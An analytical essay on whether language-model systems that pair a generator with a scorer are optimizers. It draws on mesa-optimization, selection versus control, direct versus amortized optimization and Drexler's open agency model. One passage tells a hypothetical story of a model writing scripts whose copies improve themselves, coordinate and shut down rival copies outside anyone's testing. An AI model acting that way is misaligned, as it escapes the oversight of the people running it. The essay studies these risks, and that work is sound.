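Hubinger and colleagues treat programs like AlphaGo, which combine a hand-coded tree search with learned heuristics, as optimizers that people built deliberately. They are more interested in optimizers that nobody intended. Training is itself an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights for ones that score well. The trained network usually isn't one. An image classifier, for example, applies what it learned without searching. But training could in principle produce a network that runs its own search.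 They call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, after a Greek word for "below". They expected mesa-optimizers to be hard to detect, because researchers could see little of what happens inside a network and nobody had a precise general definition of an optimizer.

So a model that engineers retrained on winning rules, and now run without the box counter, may or may not be an optimizer by this test. Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when training would favour an internal search. Training has P bits of optimization to spend on N kinds of task, each of which needs its own policy. It can spend f(x) bits on building a search routine that contributes x bits to every task, and divide the rest among the tasks. Each task then receives

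(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. Suppose P is 1,000, and a search routine that contributes 10 bits costs 100. With five box sizes, tuning alone gives each size 200 bits, and tuning with search gives 190. With 50 box sizes, the figures are 20 and 28. Search starts to pay once there are more than ten sizes.

Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable simplifications, including the assumption that every task needs a completely different policy. If the model is roughly right, training on a single problem puts little pressure on a network to develop its own search, and reinforcement learning on thousands of varied problems puts more.

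### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) responded that this definition covers only one of two things people mean by optimization. *Selection* can try any option and gets direct feedback on each, and only its final choice matters. *Control* gets a single path through the world, and every decision along it counts. Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which has to steer towards its target and can't go back to try another route. A missile that steers by fixed formulas doesn't meet the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, but most people would still consider it dangerous.

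By this distinction, best-of-n is the simplest kind of selection, a filter. Demski considers a filter weak because it selects only once, and gives natural selection as an example of how much stronger repeated selection can be. Repeated rounds with feedback also contain some control, because each evaluation uses up computing time and the system can't take back its choice of which program to try next. In AlphaEvolve, the language model makes many of these choices through the changes it makes to programs.

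A retrained model that writes one answer from beginning to end is closer to a controller, because each token limits what can sensibly follow. The packing rule is also a controller, because an item it places badly early in the day stays in that box.

| Test | One round of 1,000 | Three rounds of 1,000 with feedback | One draw from a model retrained on winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results, compared with no selection | About 10 bits | Up to about 30 bits | About 10 bits after three perfect rounds of best-of-ten |
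| Mechanism | Optimizer | Optimizer | Unknown for the model; the training process was an optimizer |
| Selection or control | Selection, as a filter | Repeated selection, guided by control | Control, which selection produced |

The answers differ because the results test compares an outcome with a baseline, the mechanism test examines what lies inside a chosen boundary, and Demski's distinction depends on whether a failed attempt can be thrown away. Demski ends up treating selection and control more as kinds of analysis than as kinds of object, since a chess program performs selection when it searches through moves and control when it plays the real game.

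Analyzed as selection, the warehouse system succeeds if its rule wins in the simulator, but analyzed as control, it succeeds only if the rule packs real items well, and those may come in different sizes. Many of the evolved rules that Sim and colleagues tested succeeded as selection but failed as control.

### Direct and amortized optimization

The three tests are of little help in predicting what the system will do on the next problem. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022) distinguishes two ways of finding a good answer to it. *Direct optimization* runs a new search for each problem, as a chess program does when it examines possible moves from the current position. *Amortized optimization* learns a mapping from problems to answers, using past problems and their successful solutions, and applies it to new problems. Collecting the solutions and learning from them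 takes a lot of work, but each later answer takes little, so the initial work is spread over many uses.

With unlimited computing power, direct optimization finds the best answer, while amortized optimization reproduces the distribution of answers in its data as accurately as possible. Millidge infers that a direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily far from its earlier behaviour, but an amortized one mostly stays close to its training data.

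An imitation-trained language model is amortized. Some people have hoped to learn how to align AI with human intentions by asking a future language model for a textbook on the subject from 2100. Millidge argues that this can't work even in theory. The internet contains no real textbooks from 2100 but plenty of speculation about what one might contain, so a better imitator will produce more realistic speculation. The request could succeed only if the model made a lucky error in imitating its data, and errors become rarer as models improve. Millidge allows that a model at some middle stage might be able to work out the solution but not yet imitate its data accurately enough to leave it out.

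The argument is strong against relying on imitation alone, but much weaker once a scorer chooses the data. When engineers retrain a model on the outputs the scorer picks, the model learns to imitate those outputs, and a better imitation of them may be further from anything a person wrote. One commenter similarly objects that people can describe anything as modelling a distribution, so the description is no evidence about safety. For example, a model given a dataset of correct solutions to alignment could copy them.

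The textbook lacks a scorer because nobody has a test that can identify a correct solution to alignment. In mathematics, a proof checker can serve as the scorer, since it can identify a valid proof that has never appeared in any text.

Another commenter compares two ways of using the same reward model. Best-of-n, which combines a generator with a scorer and which the commenter calls *rejection sampling*, is direct optimization. Reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores is amortized, because the trained model needs only one draw. If training takes as much computing as generating ten million answers, it uses less computing overall than best-of-1,000 after about 10,000 questions. The commenter adds that the two methods also differ in how true quality behaves when engineers push the score too far, as Gao and colleagues found.

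Most systems that search also use learned shortcuts, and Millidge puts AlphaGo in this group. A language model with a scorer is the same sort of hybrid. So is AlphaEvolve, although its feedback gives search more influence.

### The system around the model

Two essays argue that the *model* is the wrong thing to ask about when looking for an optimizer. In *"Aligned" foundation models don't imply aligned systems*, Max H calls "aligned model" a "type error" because alignment is a property of systems. The simplest system built on a language model produces one token for a prompt. Feeding each token back in gives ordinary text generation, and third-party code can add tools, internet access and repeated prompts. Auto-GPT, an early program of this kind, could improve if its makers used a better model, gave it more tools or wrote better code. Only the first changes the model, so tests of the model's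 behavior would not detect the other two.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) makes the case with a story. A company builds a language model that has no wants, keeps no memory between uses, and can think coherently for only about ten seconds by human standards. Someone asks it how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When asked for a better way, it writes a short script that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

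In the story, the user reads the script and doesn't run it, but the essay's writer imagines what might have happened if the user had. Most of the code might have crashed, or one copy of the model might have detected that the copies were poorly coordinated and written a better script. Later versions might have stored their results in a database and shut down less organised ones. The writer says of this process that "it is not evolving inside the model, it is evolving around the model," meaning that the system improves although the model stays the same.

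By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the original script is barely an optimizer, because it runs every idea and never compares the results. Selection begins only when a later version chooses which programs survive, and the story doesn't explain what scores them. Each of the script's attempts also sends real orders or emails instead of running in a simulator, so by Demski's distinction between selection and control, it is closer to control, where failures have consequences.

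In the comments on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a critic complains that the essay reads more like a story than an argument, and that people keep trusting metaphors about goal-seeking without examining what underlies them. The critic also denies that the ability to find good plans is separate from being an agent, since anyone who carries out a plan has to keep thinking along the way. The essay's writer replies that working out good steps is still different from wanting to take them.

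Another commenter points out that many highly optimized outputs are harmless, such as an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood. The writer agrees but says such a task is safe because it leaves little room for unusual solutions.

The critic is right that the story can't show how likely any of this is. It does show that a system's behaviour can depend on code that nobody tested when they tested the model. But to argue that a ten-line script could lead to a coordinated swarm, we need evidence that later versions keep improving. In the experiments on evolutionary loops, whether they did varied greatly with the task and the model.

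### The company analogy

A commenter on Max H's essay asks whether the same thing happens in a company, which can act against its customers' interests even though every employee means well. The comparison is closer if one assumes, as the essay does, that the model shares human values and the system around it may not. That assumption weakens the usual objection that companies, unlike AI, consist of humans, who at least partly share one another's values.

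Max H accepts the comparison for that purpose but doubts that companies are good optimizers, since a single chief executive usually makes better decisions than a committee. The commenter who gave the example of the gym's phone menu answers that most of a company's optimization comes from many employees trying things and repeating what works. As evidence, the commenter describes a startup founder who copied tricks that other firms seemed to use on their customers. Some worked, but most drove customers away without bringing in much money. Trying each trick on a small scale first would have exposed the bad ones.

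This supports the idea that repeated selection can beat a clever plan, though one startup is weak evidence. The commenter adds that companies are better than individuals at reaching states in which the company controls many resources, but worse at reaching arbitrary states. Their skill depends on which results they keep, and they mostly keep the profitable ones.

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes companies as having two levels. Managers plan quickly and may be wrong, while bankruptcy is a slow but accurate test of whether the plans worked. AlphaEvolve has a similar structure when people check its winners. The scorer is fast but has gaps, and the slower human check catches some of what it misses. The analogy helps us ask which level sets the standard, but it doesn't show how strong the selection is.

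### Separate proposers and critics

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Eric Drexler also starts from a generator and selection but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. He observes that language models produce many different outputs and that people discard most of them, and he proposes organising large projects the same way. Several models propose plans, other models criticise them, people choose with the critics' help, and separate systems carry out small steps within fixed budgets and schedules while others monitor the results. Goals come in as prompts, so people can change a goal by writing a new prompt, without having to overcome an agent that defends it.

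The combination is generate-and-test, but no single part both has a goal and acts on it. Each role can go to a highly capable model because the safety comes from separating the roles.

One objection in the comments is that a system can drift even when all its parts behave well, as in a tragedy of the commons, where each farmer sensibly adds one more cow and the shared pasture fails. Corporations and ant colonies also have separate parts, and their goals can be very hard to change. The whole system may therefore still be a concern even when the roles are separated.

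Another objection is that the people decide only a small part of the plan. A commenter estimates that reading more than about four billion proposals would never be worthwhile. Choosing one of four billion conveys 32 bits, or four bytes, about what the people want. A serious plan contains thousands of bytes, and the generator determines the rest. If people instead compared two proposals at a time and the generator took each verdict into account, the same four billion proposals could convey up to two billion bits.

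More feedback would give people far more influence, but it would also remove the protection of a typical generator. Two billion rounds of best-of-two can in principle raise the odds of an outcome by a factor of 2 to the power of two billion, which is no practical limit. Safety would then depend more on people's judgment and less on what the generator typically produces.

People are also slow to judge plans, so one commenter suggests that an AI model could judge whether the plans meet people's preferences. The plans would then be selected by the model's estimate of those preferences, which is again a proxy score, and the arrangement would be much closer to an ordinary evolutionary loop. Drexler's reading therefore fits best when people make the choices themselves and are in a position to refuse every plan.

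### When the label matters

Much of the dispute over whether the combination is an optimizer is about what the word means. Best-of-two and 1,000 rounds of feedback are both optimizers in the sense that they select for higher-scoring outputs. But best-of-two can at most double the probability of any output, while 1,000 rounds of feedback may produce things the generator would essentially never write on its own. Predicting how far the outputs depart from the generator's requires the number of samples and rounds, and some measure of how much feedback changes later proposals.

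The mechanism matters more when the problem changes. Suppose one warehouse uses best-of-1,000, and another uses a model that engineers retrained until a single draw does as well. Their rules are equally good for boxes of 150 units. If both switch to boxes of 200 units, the first only has to change one number in its simulator, and its next winner will suit the new boxes. The second may keep getting rules for the old boxes until someone retrains the model.

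It is also easier to find out what standard the system follows in the first warehouse, where the standard is a program that anyone can read and replace, than in the second, where it remains only as tendencies encoded in the model's weights. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and its training scores would be the same either way. Similarly, a retrained packing model could have learned to save boxes or to leave the particular gaps that saved boxes in training.

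A separate scorer may still apply a bad standard, but people can change the standard without changing the generator. If the warehouse replaced its box counter with a manager who marks down unfamiliar rules, the same 1,000 samples would probably yield something close to BestFit.
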